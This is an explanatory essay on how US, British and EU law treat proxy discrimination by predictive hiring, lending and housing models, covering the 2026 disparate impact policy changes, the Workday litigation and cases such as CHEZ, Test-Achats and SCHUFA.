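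The 1978 Guidelines call for much more. An employer whose selection process has an adverse impact should produce a validation study. The study may show that scores correlate with important elements of work behaviour, that the test's content represents the job, or that the test measures characteristics the job needs. For the first kind of study alone, the Office counts 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines call essential, a number it considers absurd. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that a group of former officials of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, objects to the presumption that replaces these requirements. The group argues that the presumption contradicts the statute and would let employers use AI tools without checking them against what the job requires.

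The lenient standard would allow the invented postcode. Giving everyone a score of 10% produces an average squared error of 0.0900, and the postcode model reduces this by 1%, to 0.0891. The improvement is real, and a rational lender might want it, but all of it comes from the postcode's link with race. An employer can't hire by race even if race predicts performance, and the 1991 Act rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. It would be strange if a feature could be justified by accuracy that comes entirely from its link with the forbidden attribute.

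A model's accuracy is also measured only against the recorded target. Like the hospital software and the British medical school's program, a model can predict that target well and still fail to predict what the organisation wants to know. Title VII requires a practice to be related to "the position in question", so an employer should have to defend its choice of target as well as the prediction.

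Accuracy is probably necessary but not sufficient to justify a model that works through proxies. An employer should show that the target measures something the job needs, and that the model still predicts the target when the protected attribute is held constant. Savings would pass that test, but the postcode would not. No statute explicitly requires this, and many employers lack the data on race to do it.

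### When another model is equally effective

A plaintiff can still win after the employer has justified its model, by proposing a better one. The statute refers to an "alternative employment practice" that the employer "refuses to adopt". In its summary of this provision, the Office of Legal Counsel adds the words "equally effective", which it takes from *Watson* and *Wards Cove*, and it counts cost and other burdens as part of effectiveness. The Office says the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

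The statute gives this some support, but less than the Office wants. The 1991 Act defines an alternative practice by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Court had already decided *Watson* by then, but only four justices supported its passage on cost. Earlier, in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Court had referred to devices that would also serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect.

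Sometimes the choice is easy. If the invented lender scores by savings instead of postcode, it makes more loans, has fewer defaults and refuses fewer Bs. Its only plausible objection is the cost of finding out about people's savings.

More often, the alternative will look slightly worse. Suppose another model approves 500 people with a much smaller gap between the groups, and 37 of them default, compared with 35 under the lender's model. Chance alone would move the count by about six between samples of 500, so the data can't show which model is more accurate. A court that rejected alternatives only for a meaningful loss of accuracy would accept this one. Under the Office's reading, the lender could call the matter debatable and keep its model. Some uncertainty will almost always remain, so the party that has to resolve it will usually lose.

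The result also depends on who defines the purpose. The revised hospital software, which also predicts health, is more effective if the purpose is to find patients who need extra care, but the original may be more effective if the purpose is to predict next year's bills. The Office would give employers wide latitude to define their goals, which in practice would let them decide much of this stage in advance.

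### The constitutional objection

The strict readings of all three stages come from an argument that disparate impact law forces people to discriminate. The best-known statement of that argument is in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a suit.

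Justice Scalia agreed but wanted to go further. He argued that if the government may not discriminate by race, it also may not order private employers to do so. Disparate impact liability, he wrote, places "a racial thumb on the scales" because it makes employers look at the racial results of their policies and change the policies in response. He suggested that the doctrine might survive as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" hidden discrimination, and predicted that the Court would eventually have to settle the conflict.

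The Office of Legal Counsel based its June 9 opinion on that suggestion. It also drew on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office concluded that Title VII must work the same way. It reads *Griggs* as a case about probable intent, pointing to Duke Power's racially segregated jobs and the timing of its new test.

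The objection is strongest if nearly every criterion has a disparate impact on some group. Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that it is hard to think of a real job qualification that doesn't. The savings score's ratio of 0.67 is below four-fifths, which suggests she has a point about the four-fifths rule. But an employer that loses at the disparity stage can still justify its criterion. Her argument works against a legal system where justification is so burdensome that a quota looks easier, but it is weaker where a sound study is enough.

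Critics of the opinion dispute its legal reasoning and its evidence. In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that Title VII has never required racial proportionality and that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. The former EEOC officials add that Scalia wrote only for himself in *Ricci* and that *Callais* concerned a very different subject, deliberately race-based districts.

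The majority in *Ricci* also allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This matters for models because a developer can compare many versions before anyone applies. The Office's view that a neutral measure becomes discriminatory when its purpose is to change the racial balance is hard to reconcile with much of this freedom to design in advance.

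Morenoff criticizes the opinion from the opposite side. If the text of Title VII bans only intentional discrimination, he argues, it leaves no room for disparate impact liability, even in the reduced form the Office proposes. The 1991 Act is the main obstacle to his view, because it sets out how a plaintiff proves an unlawful disparate impact. The Act also counts against the Office's view, because Congress used it to place the burden of justification on employers after the Court had put it on workers. That would be odd if disparate impact were only a device for detecting motive. The Office also acknowledges that the *Griggs* Court ruled for the workers even though lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

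### What happens to a proxy nobody intended

The outcome for the blind lender depends on which reading applies. Under the older reading, a B who was refused a mortgage could cite the ratio of 0.25, and the lender would then have to justify using the postcode. Its lack of bad intentions would be no defence. Under the Office's reading, the B would have to show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, which would be hard because the lender never considered race and the postcode does predict defaults.

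A trained model nearly always passes the Office's version of the justification stage. Training keeps a feature only if it helps to predict the target, so almost every feature has a plausible connection to the target. The requirement was meant to catch arbitrary barriers, such as a manager's preference for an irrelevant diploma. Training removes much of that arbitrariness but leaves the proxies, which help to predict the target because they carry information about the group.

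Some liability would remain. If someone showed the lender that savings predicted better than the postcode, cost little to collect and led to fewer refusals of Bs, and the lender still insisted on the postcode, even the Office would allow an inference that race played a part. A lender that knowingly picked the postcode to keep Bs out would be liable under any reading. But both cases depend on somebody discovering the proxy, which an organisation is unlikely to do if it doesn't look.

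The opinion doesn't bind the courts or stop private suits, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* points out, so judges can keep applying the older reading of Title VII for now. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which welcomes the opinion, predicts that the EEOC will sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims. Those suits would bring the constitutional question before the courts.

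Even if the Office of Legal Counsel's view prevailed completely, the law would not treat all proxies alike. The Office does not address age discrimination at work, because the Constitution does not give age the same protection as race. The Americans with Disabilities Act explicitly bans selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" people with disabilities. An employer could therefore use a model with an accidental proxy for race at little legal risk, and still face a claim because the same feature tracks disability.

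## Who can still bring a disparate impact claim in the United States?

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability wherever possible. The order binds federal agencies, but it can't repeal a statute or stop private people from suing under one.

A person's legal options after a model turns them down therefore depend heavily on the kind of decision. If the invented lender refuses a B a mortgage because of the postcode, the applicant can bring a disparate impact claim, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2015. If the lender uses the same score to refuse them a car loan, they may have no federal claim unless the lender meant to discriminate.

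### Jobs: what the EEOC has stopped doing

Workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and the EEOC can't remove it. But in September 2025 the agency told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers have to file a charge with the EEOC before they sue, and they can still go to court after the agency closes it. They lose the agency's investigation, though, in which it can demand an employer's records long before a private plaintiff could.

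The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that the agency has split the withdrawal into two rules, one of which would remove the parts on how to measure adverse impact and how to validate a test. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The Office of Personnel Management, which writes the rules for federal hiring, has already dropped the Guidelines from its own regulations, after the Justice Department's opinion of June 9 called them unlawful.

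Plaintiffs don't need the Guidelines' advice, because the statute itself sets out the three stages of a claim. The other rule could hurt them more, because it would end employers' duty to keep records that show how their selection procedures affect each group. The EEOC also wants to stop collecting the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. According to Seyfarth, employers have relied on these requirements as their legal basis for collecting such data from workers and applicants. Without the data, nobody can calculate an adverse impact ratio, and employers can't check their own models by refitting them with group membership included.

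In October 2026 the commissioners went further and voted to withdraw 2012 guidance on how employers should screen applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). An arrest record can stand in for race if police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct.

### Older job applicants

Age claims fall under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but employers can defend themselves more easily than under Title VII, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. An employer might well meet that test with a model that marks people down for having earned their last qualification long ago, even if most of the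 people it rejects are over 50.

It is also unclear whether job applicants can bring these claims. The relevant part of the Act bars practices that "adversely affect his status as an employee", and an applicant isn't an employee yet. The appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, whose territories include Chicago and Atlanta, have held that applicants can't sue on this basis. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that they can, in a suit by Derek Mobley and others against Workday.

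Workday had argued that Congress's failed attempt to add applicants to the Act suggested that the Act did not cover them. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. She also found the EEOC's longstanding view that the Act covers applicants persuasive, although she did not have to follow it. That support could weaken if the EEOC changed its view. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question midcase because she found that doing so would not advance the litigation, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. For now, an older applicant's rights depend partly on where the case is heard.

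### The case against Workday

Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that every one rejected him. The rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he concluded that the decisions were automated. He sued Workday rather than the employers, so he had to show that the discrimination laws cover it. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

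This part of the case could matter beyond Workday. An applicant rejected once by each of 100 employers has only a weak claim against each one, but if the vendor is responsible, all 100 rejections become evidence about a single product.

Workday says publicly that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That may be true, but the invented lender could also say that it looks only at postcodes. One of Mobley's co-plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, who has had cancer and has asthma, brought a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Lin dismissed it in March 2026 because the complaint did not explain how the software could disadvantage people with physical disabilities. Hughes then added an allegation that the tools can pick up breaks in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and mark people down for the health problems these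 imply.

Lin let the claim go ahead on June 22. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday had objected that the court never gave permission for a new theory of proxy discrimination, and Lin decided that the new allegations were within the permission she had given. News reports presented the decision more broadly, as a ruling on proxies for disability. Hughes still has to prove that the software does what she alleges.

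On the same day Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for applicants who live outside the state and applied for jobs outside it. Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and a 2023 California Supreme Court decision makes an agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination. Many companies that build screening software are based in California, so the state's law could cover a good part of the country's automated hiring.

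### Whether applicants can sue together

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets similar applicants opt in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her reasoning that the main question was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40, and that common evidence could answer it regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin rejected the objection, saying, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

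More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to deny the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that the case concerns three different features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Lin has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

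The objection about the three features is serious because a plaintiff has to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity, and three products trained on different data look more like three practices than one. The plaintiffs could answer the objection by splitting the case by feature.

I'd give less weight to

Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail anyway, and a list of unsuccessful applicants can't show whether older applicants failed more often where the features were on.

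The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is probably a lack of data. Workday says there is no evidence that its features ever scored most of the people who joined the case, but an applicant can't know which features an employer had switched on. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records the plaintiffs obtained don't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. The court had already ruled that Workday's own bias tests were privileged. To prove an effect on older people, the plaintiffs could estimate age from graduation years, much as lenders estimate race from names and addresses, but the estimates would have similar errors.

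### What a single audit can miss

*Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in Michigan in August 2025, is a more conventional suit against the employer. According to Swisher's summary, the complaint alleges that the radio company used screening tools from the vendor iCIMS that relied on schools, employment history and ZIP codes, and that these disproportionately shut out African American applicants. Besides Title VII, Harper relies on Section 1981, a civil rights statute from 1866 that covers contracts. That claim will be harder to win because it requires proof of intent.

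Harper's allegations are consistent with recent research. Swisher cites *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), in which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in applicant screening algorithms. In a monoculture, many employers rely on the same algorithm, so a person it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, describes Stanford research showing that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

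An invented example shows how that can happen. A tool screens 500 white and 500 Black applicants for each of two jobs. For the first job it passes 300 white applicants and 150 Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.50. For the second it passes 150 white applicants and 270 Black applicants. Across both jobs it passes 45% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.93, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But Black applicants for the first job still passed at half the rate of white applicants, and the results for the second job do not help them.

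The plaintiffs in the Workday case want to show one effect across hundreds of employers, but an average could hide the disparities that do exist. Workday wants the court to look job by job, which is where the largest disparities would appear.

### Housing and home insurance

The Fair Housing Act lets people who have suffered housing discrimination sue in federal court without going to an agency first. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote a rule for disparate impact claims under the Act in 2013 and replaced it in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the replacement before it took effect. HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023. In January 2026 it proposed to remove the rule and leave the subject to the courts.

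HUD (2026) exaggerates when it says in its notice that its rules presumed discrimination whenever there was "any variance in outcomes". The same notice describes a rule under which a practice "may still be lawful" if the defendant can justify it. HUD's legal argument is better. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so HUD's rule would no longer bind a court that disagreed with it.

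HUD concludes that removing its disparate impact rule would change nobody's rights. That is nearly true for people with lawyers, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision does not depend on the rule, but it is less true for people who rely on HUD to investigate their complaints.

The leading case on algorithms is *Huskey v. State Farm*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that the insurer's automated tools for processing home insurance claims produced statistically significant racial disparities. In September 2023 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss their claim under the part of the Fair Housing Act that bans discrimination in the terms of a sale or rental and in related services. The judge dismissed their claims under the parts covering refusals to make housing available and home loans and similar transactions, but allowed the plaintiffs to refile them. The judge decided only that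 the allegations, if true, could amount to unlawful discrimination, and did not decide whether State Farm's tools worked through proxies for race.

The Fair Housing Act covers home insurance because of its connection with housing. Insurers used the credit-based scores that the FTC studied in 2007 to set car insurance premiums, so drivers who object to those scores have to rely on state law.

### Other loans

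Anyone refused a car loan, credit card or personal loan has to rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, where the federal position has changed most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the Act. From 1977 that regulation referred to an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*, but since July 21, 2026 it has stated that the Act does not provide for one. The new official commentary still forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only if a lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

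Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC, which also enforces the Act, has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. The agency had requested the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 12, 2026, which contains the argument from the statute's text.

That argument starts from the phrases the Supreme Court relied on when it found disparate impact liability in other statutes. Title VII and the age discrimination act refer to practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act refers to acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. These phrases concern results, and the credit act has no such phrase. It only forbids a lender to "discriminate against" an applicant "on the basis of" a protected attribute or "because" of certain facts. The Office quotes a scholar who is sympathetic to disparate impact claims under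 the credit act but concedes that the Court's textual analysis doesn't support them.

The Office's argument is weakest on the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. That part also lacks the phrase, and its wording is much like the credit act's, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under it. The Office answers that the home loan provision takes its meaning from the adjacent provision on sales and rentals, and that the credit act has no such adjacent provision. This is a reasonable reading of a short passage in the Court's opinion, but a lower court could fairly read the passage the other way.

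The credit act's history is also better evidence for a race claim than the Office allows. Congress passed the act in 1974 to cover sex and marital status. When it added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976, its committees wrote in their reports that courts and agencies should look at the effects of lenders' practices, with *Griggs* as a guide. Several courts relied on these reports, including the one that heard Mrs Cherry's case about Amoco's ZIP codes. The Office dismisses them as a later Congress's views on an earlier Congress's words. That is fair for sex, but it was the 1976 Congress that banned racial discrimination in lending. Still, the reports aren't law, and many judges now give them little weight.

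When the Office wrote, appeals courts had not settled whether such claims exist. By its count, three had assumed for the sake of argument that they do, though one of those, the D.C. Circuit, had hinted that it would probably disagree. A fourth, the Ninth Circuit, had said that a plaintiff need not show intent, but in a case about a different question.

### Challenges to the credit rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, has sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The group argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the Bureau allowed only 32 days for comment and answered more than 60,000 comments inadequately, that its cost-benefit analysis was deficient, and that its acting director had no authority to hold the post. The suit is in federal court in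 Washington, so any appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit. Given that court's earlier hint, the procedural arguments may be the group's best chance. If the group won on those grounds, the court would strike down the rule without deciding what the Act means.

Individual borrowers can also ask a court to ignore the CFPB's reading. Under *Loper Bright*, judges owe the new interpretation no more deference than the old one. But the Act protects lenders who act in good faith in conformity with a CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that kept a model with a large disparity after July 2026 could argue that this protection covers it. It is debatable whether using a model counts as acting "in conformity" with a rule that merely does not forbid it.

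The rule made two other changes relevant to proxies. The old regulation barred "acts or practices" that would discourage people from applying for credit, but the new one covers only statements and images. Suppose the invented lender's advertising software learns to show its best offers mainly in postcode 0. Nobody in postcode 1 sees a discouraging statement, so the new provision probably doesn't apply. NCLC expects more digital redlining of this kind. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which had been a lawful way to reach groups that ordinary scoring left out.

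### Universities, hospitals and other funded bodies

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Most universities and hospitals receive it, so Title VI covers most of the models that predict which students will finish a degree or which patients need extra care.

Private individuals have not been able to bring disparate impact claims under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court held that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination and that individuals can't sue to enforce agency regulations that go further. After that, only the agencies could act on a disparity without proof of intent, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

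If a university's model rejects an applicant because of a racial proxy, the applicant has no disparate impact claim under Title VI, and the Justice Department won't bring one. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services extends the ban on discrimination to software that supports decisions about patients, but, as Swisher notes, the department declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly. This gap is notable because hospital software that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs was among the best-known examples of proxy discrimination.

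### What state law adds

State law matters most where federal law has been cut back. Every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, and state courts need not follow the CFPB's reading of the federal Act. But not all of these statutes cover unintentional discrimination. NCLC singles out the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland amended its fair housing law in 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest in 2025. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted a disparate impact rule in December 2025, and mortgage bankers have challenged it in court.

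Laws written specifically for AI have been less successful. Starting at the end of June 2026, Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required employers who use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The legislature has since replaced it with SB 26-189.

| Decision | Federal enforcement | Private suit for disparate impact | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: race, sex, religion, national origin | EEOC closes charges based only on impact and plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines | Yes, under Title VII | California's act can cover tools run from the state |
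| Jobs: age | EEOC closes charges based only on impact | Employees can sue; courts disagree about applicants | California's act also covers age |
| Housing, mortgages and home insurance | HUD proposed in January 2026 to remove its rule | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | State fair housing laws, such as Maryland's |
| Other credit | CFPB and FTC no longer recognise or enforce impact claims | Uncertain; a court would have to reject the CFPB's reading | Varies; strong in New York and Massachusetts, among others |
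| Federally funded programmes | Justice Department removed impact from its Title VI rule | No, since *Sandoval* | Varies by state |

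## How do European and British law treat proxies?

British and European Union legislation explicitly covers unintentional discrimination, so the dispute that dominates American law hardly arises. Lawyers instead argue about which of two kinds of discrimination a proxy falls under, because an organisation can justify one kind but usually not the other.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct and indirect discrimination are the European counterparts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Britain's Equality Act 2010 and a set of EU directives ban both. An organisation can justify a rule that would otherwise be indirect discrimination by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The EU's bans on race and sex discrimination also cover services such as loans. Its directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work, though many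 national laws go further.

Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent. To prove direct discrimination, a claimant only has to show that the protected characteristic was a ground for the decision. The organisation generally can't then justify the decision, except in age cases. So if using a postcode counted as direct race discrimination, a lender couldn't justify it by showing that postcodes predict default well.

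If using the postcode is indirect discrimination, the hypothetical lender can argue that it needs the postcode to limit defaults. That aim is legitimate, but the postcode barely improves the model's accuracy, and a score based on savings would do better where savings drive repayment. An American applicant would have to propose the savings score as an alternative, but in Europe the lender has to show that its own method is necessary, which is hard if a less harmful one works.

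The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants also don't have to explain why a rule hurts their group. Civil servants had to pass a skills test before they could be promoted. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The ruling should help people challenging an opaque model, because they can treat the whole model as the rule without analysing each feature.

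### When a neutral rule stands for the protected characteristic

In the leading British case, *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people over the state pension age swim free. The pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men. The House of Lords still found direct sex discrimination, by three votes to two, because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

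British judges later drew a test of "exact correspondence" from the case. Everyone the rule disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The Eastleigh rule met the test even though men over 65 also swam free.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) asks whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* notes that the court has found such a link between pregnancy and sex, and between marriage and sexual orientation where same-sex couples could not marry. In *WABE* (2021), the court held that an employer's ban on all visible religious and political signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on large signs alone could be, because some religions require a head covering. Some people wear large signs for political reasons, so wearing one does not correspond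 exactly to religion. The European test is therefore somewhat looser than the British one.

EU protection against proxy discrimination still has limits. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen buying a car on credit for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia. The Court refused to presume that a person's country of birth reveals their ethnic origin. In the American census data with the "husband" column, all 23 people born in Laos belonged to the same racial category, but a court that followed *Jyske Finans* would probably not accept birthplace as a stand-in for race.

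A place can also be a proxy if an organisation chose it because of who lives there. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres up on poles, where customers could not read them, while meters elsewhere were at about 1.70 metres. The company said that people in the district tampered with meters. The Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. The company's failure to produce evidence of the tampering could count against it. Even if the discrimination was only indirect, the Court doubted that the company could justify a practice so insulting to a whole district.

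The woman who complained ran a shop there and was not Roma, but the Court let her rely on the ban because she suffered the same disadvantage. On that reasoning, a member of group A who is refused a loan for living in postcode 1 could have a claim too.

*CHEZ* helps little against a lender that trained a model on postcodes without thinking about race. But the ruling covers practices that a company introduces or *maintains* for reasons related to race. A lender that kept using postcodes after learning that they are predictive only because of their link to race would find it harder to defend itself.

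### Predicting accurately by sex

In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU settled how far accuracy can excuse direct discrimination, at least for sex. An EU directive let countries exempt insurers from equal treatment if sex was a determining factor in their risk calculations. Women have fewer car accidents and live longer, so insurers charged them less for car cover and paid them smaller annuities. A Belgian consumer association challenged the exemption, and the court struck it down from 21 December 2012 because it had no time limit and could have delayed equal treatment indefinitely.

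Insurers then needed to know which substitutes for sex they could still use. The European Commission's guidelines allowed factors that correlate with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if men drive most of the cars that have one. In practice, this means checking that engine size still predicts claims among men and among women, which is the same check as refitting a model with the protected attribute included. The invented postcode would fail because it predicts nothing within either group.

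### Can a model discriminate directly through a proxy?

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth, Binns and Adams-Prassl) argues that some predictive models discriminate directly even though nobody gave them the protected attribute. Its test requires proxy capacity and proxy use, and adds the legal conditions that the feature, or combination of features, must be inextricably linked to the attribute and that using it must lead to worse treatment.

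The feature need not be the main cause of the decision, as long as it had a significant influence. A low score can by itself count as worse treatment. Suppose a bank's model gives extra points for being married, in a country where same-sex couples can't marry. A gay applicant who just misses the cut-off because they lack those points would have a claim of direct discrimination, and the bank could not defend itself by showing that married people repay more often.

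This argument risks erasing the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. If using a feature that correlates with the attribute counted as direct discrimination, almost any model would discriminate directly, and companies could no longer justify using features that predict well for good reasons.

Weerts and her co-authors conclude from the case law that courts find direct discrimination only when a proxy has a deterministic link to the protected characteristic. They describe this link with a "but for" question: would this person have met the criterion but for the protected characteristic? A statistical link leads only to indirect discrimination. The postcode then seems to count as indirect discrimination, because 100 As live in postcode 1 and get the same bad score.

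That answer fits the British test of exact correspondence well, but it fits the "but for" question less well. Suppose landlords in postcode 0 had turned Bs away. A B in postcode 1 could then truthfully say "I would live in postcode 0 but for my group", which makes using the postcode look like direct discrimination even though As suffer from it too. The paper concedes that courts have never treated "but for" as the whole test. It gives the example of a woman who works at a women-only gym and steals from the changing room. She could not have done so if she had been a man, but her employer dismisses her for theft.

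An employer's model that combines 200 weak clues can predict a person's group correctly about 92% of the time, and it can use that prediction almost as effectively as a column for race. Because the prediction is sometimes wrong, the model discriminates only indirectly under a deterministic test. The test mostly catches features like "husband" and "wife", which a careful developer would remove anyway. Searching a large dataset for perfect links also turns up some that exist by chance. The framework is probably right about the law but will decide few cases about large models, where the argument will be over justification.

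### A Finnish loan and Dutch student grants

In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered a credit company's refusal to lend a man money for building materials he wanted to buy online. He had no record of missed payments. The company hadn't looked at his income and had scored him on statistics about other people, using sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence. Women scored higher than men, and Swedish speakers higher than Finnish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found discrimination, prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

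This was an easy case because the company used the protected characteristics openly. If it had dropped sex and language but kept residence and a hundred purchasing habits, the applicant could not have identified the variables that led the company to refuse him the loan.

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk profile to choose whom to check for false claims, sometimes by visiting their homes. The profile rated students as riskier if they were younger, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents. Age was the only protected characteristic it used, but students with a migration background were more likely to take vocational courses and live near their parents, so DUO checked them more often.

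According to the Dutch data protection authority, DUO selected about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022 partly on the basis of this profile. The consultancy PwC investigated and concluded that the agency had discriminated indirectly. The education minister apologised in March 2024, and the government later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

Each feature in DUO's profile had some plausible connection with fraud. For example, someone who claims to live 500 metres from their parents may well be living with them. Such a connection would probably satisfy the US Office of Legal Counsel's standard for disparate impact, but it is not enough in Europe. DUO also needed evidence that the profile detected fraud well enough to justify the extra suspicion it put on one group, and its evidence was not good enough.

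### What data protection law adds

A refused applicant usually can't prove any of this without knowing how the score worked. European discrimination law shifts the burden of proof once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, but someone still has to find those facts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people some ways to find them.

Article 22 gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and national law. Credit agencies used to say that it did not apply to them because banks make the decisions. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave the lender a negative report on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details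 a trade secret. The lender could not explain the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court as noting that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The word "solely" is still a weak point in Article 22, because a company can put an employee between the score and the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites warnings that such employees often just approve what the computer recommends. After SCHUFA, that kind of approval may not be enough to avoid the rule.

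The German statute in the case also contained a rare explicit rule about a proxy. A company could not use a score calculated exclusively from address data, and it had to notify people before using their address at all. The invented postcode lender would have broken this rule, but it could have complied by adding any other relevant feature, such as the prepaid phone, and the postcode would have kept most of its weight in the score.

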